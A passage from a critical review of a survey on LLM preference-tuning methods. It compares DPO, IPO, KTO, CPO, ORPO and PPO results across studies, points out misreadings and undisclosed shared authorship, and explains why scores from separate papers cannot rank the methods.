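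The evidence for the last criticism comes from the paper that introduced PAFT, and seven of that paper's eight authors also wrote the survey. PAFT merges the results of separate SFT and DPO runs. To help with the merging, it adds a penalty during SFT that keeps many of the changes to the model near zero. PAFT outperformed ORPO, among other methods. The survey cites the PAFT paper but does not mention the shared authorship, and its closing section repeats, without a citation, the claim that ORPO's approach lowers performance. The finding may be correct, but an independent test would be a better basis for ruling out ORPO.

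### Two comparative studies

Saeidi and colleagues compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks. They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on UltraFeedback, starting from an SFT model, a pretrained model without SFT, or an instruction-tuned model. The survey reports that KTO consistently beat the other methods on most benchmarks. Starting from the SFT model, KTO led on every benchmark except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the SFT model alone scored 60.9 and all four methods scored between 59.1 and 59.9.

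KTO's lead was much weaker with the instruction-tuned model. Among the four methods, it came first outright on five of the 13 benchmarks, four of them by less than 0.3 points, and tied for first on two others. CPO did best on school mathematics, DPO on truthfulness and IPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations. Saeidi and colleagues write that KTO surpassed the others on MT-Bench, although their table gives IPO 7.60 and KTO 7.51. The survey repeats their claim of substantial gains in mathematics, but with this model KTO improved on SFT by only 0.6 points and DPO scored 4.1 points below SFT.

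Wang and colleagues also report that DPO and IPO got significantly worse without SFT, while KTO and CPO did not. This is true on MT-Bench, but on MMLU all four methods scored between 2.6 and 3.5 points higher without SFT, so whether to keep the SFT stage for DPO depends on the task.

Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, using Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for the programming results below. The dialogue reward comes from a model not used in training, and helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model released with the safety dataset.

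| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dataset, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety dataset, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, competition problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

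Most of these results fit the survey's summary that PPO beat iterative DPO and iterative DPO beat DPO. The exceptions are on the safety dataset, where iterative DPO matched PPO on safety and was no more helpful than DPO. PPO's lead over iterative DPO in dialogue was also modest, with GPT-4 preferring PPO's response in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, and the rest tied.

The gap was widest in programming, where PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Because this feedback didn't come from people, the results are weak evidence about which method learns better from human preferences. PPO's results also depended on careful tuning. A basic version solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Normalizing the advantage estimates, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%.

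Xu, Fu and colleagues introduced those three techniques to improve PPO's performance in general. Wang and colleagues misread the study when they present the techniques as PPO's way of handling distribution shift. Xu, Fu and colleagues attribute PPO's resistance to distribution shift to training on responses the policy has just generated and applying the KL penalty to them.

### Scores from separate papers

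Most results in the survey come from papers that each tested their own method, and their scores can't be used to rank the methods. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers one model's responses to another's, Wang and colleagues report 12.2% for ORPO, 28.5% for SPPO and 33% for DNO (direct Nash optimization), which also trains on repeated comparisons of a model's own responses. But SPPO started from an instruction-tuned Mistral and DNO from Orca 2.5. The SPPO figure is also corrected for response length, which matters because, as the survey notes, judge models tend to favor long answers.

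The starting model can matter more than the choice of method. ORPO's reported MT-Bench score is 7.32, while Saeidi and colleagues got 7.47 from an instruction-tuned Mistral with further SFT and none of the four preference methods. Tuning also matters, as PPO's 26-point improvement on APPS shows. Researchers have more reason to tune a method they introduce than its rivals, so even a comparison within one paper may favor the new method.

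Later evidence on DPO and PPO is less direct. The 2026 version of *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* says that RLHF is still dominant for alignment, but that DPO can match or exceed PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control and summarization with fewer resources. Wang and colleagues considered these same simple tasks an insufficient test. The later survey's statement is compatible with PPO's lead on harder problems, but it is not a new controlled comparison, so it cannot establish whether the 2024 ranking holds for newer models.
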